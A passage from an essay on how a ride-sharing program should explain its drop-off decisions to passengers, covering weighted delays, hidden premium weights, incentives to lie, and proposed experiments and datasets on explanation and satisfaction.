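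Mirsky and colleagues also warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. Suppose the taxi program minimises the weighted delay, w_A × (Alice's delay) + w_B × (Bob's delay). Dropping Alice off first gives a weighted delay of 5w_B and dropping Bob off first gives 15w_A, so Alice goes first unless Bob's time counts more than three times as much as hers. Telling Bob this addresses his objection directly, since equal weights would give the same order, and can be done without mentioning Alice's job.

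Now suppose Bob pays for a premium account that gives his time a weight of 4 and Alice's a weight of 1. The weighted times become 20 if Alice goes first and 15 if Bob does, so Bob goes first. If Alice hears only that the program chose the most efficient order, she can't tell that Bob's subscription put him first. When the outcome depends on the weights, the explanation should mention them.

Formal argumentation is one option that Mirsky and colleagues favour. It sets rules for what each side may say and when the exchange ends, and it can show which claims defeat which. A language model could turn Bob's complaint into claims of this kind, but the result would be only as reliable as the model's interpretation of his words.

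Telling people the reasons for a decision can also encourage them to lie. Once Bob hears that Alice goes first because she would otherwise be late, he may invent an early meeting tomorrow. Mirsky and colleagues point to rules under which, given certain assumptions, telling the truth is each person's best strategy. Without such rules, the program may have to verify claims or ignore them.

### Questions that experiments could answer

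Kraus and colleagues list several directions for research, which can be turned into questions with measurable answers:

- *Can a model of satisfaction tell fair decisions from unfair ones?* Researchers could show people fair and unfair rides with no explanation, a random one or the one that the model selects. A model worth using would raise ratings of the fair rides and leave those of the unfair rides about the same.
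- *Does dialogue work better than one well-chosen explanation?* Kraus and colleagues suggest planning a dialogue around an uncertain estimate of what the user believes. An experiment could plant a wrong travel time in some of the decisions and count how many people discover it with and without the chance to ask questions.
- *Does satisfaction last?* An explanation may please Bob today but not after a month of being dropped second. A field study could show half of a service's regular passengers a running record of how often they had given way to others. If their satisfaction fell, it had probably depended on their not knowing.
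- *Do the results carry over to other people and settings?* This requires shared data. Gyevnar and colleagues have released 1,308 human explanations of 14 driving scenarios, with ratings. Zar, Hazon and Azaria, in *Satisfaction from shared rides*, provide ratings from 1 to 7 by people who saw all the known facts about a ride, a random selection or a deliberate one.

A dataset covering both passengers in the same ride would be more useful for studying privacy and fairness. It could record how satisfied each passenger was and what each could infer about the other. Researchers could then measure how much each disclosure adds to satisfaction. If "You save $10" pleased Bob nearly as much as hearing about Alice's class, there would be little reason for the program to mention her job.
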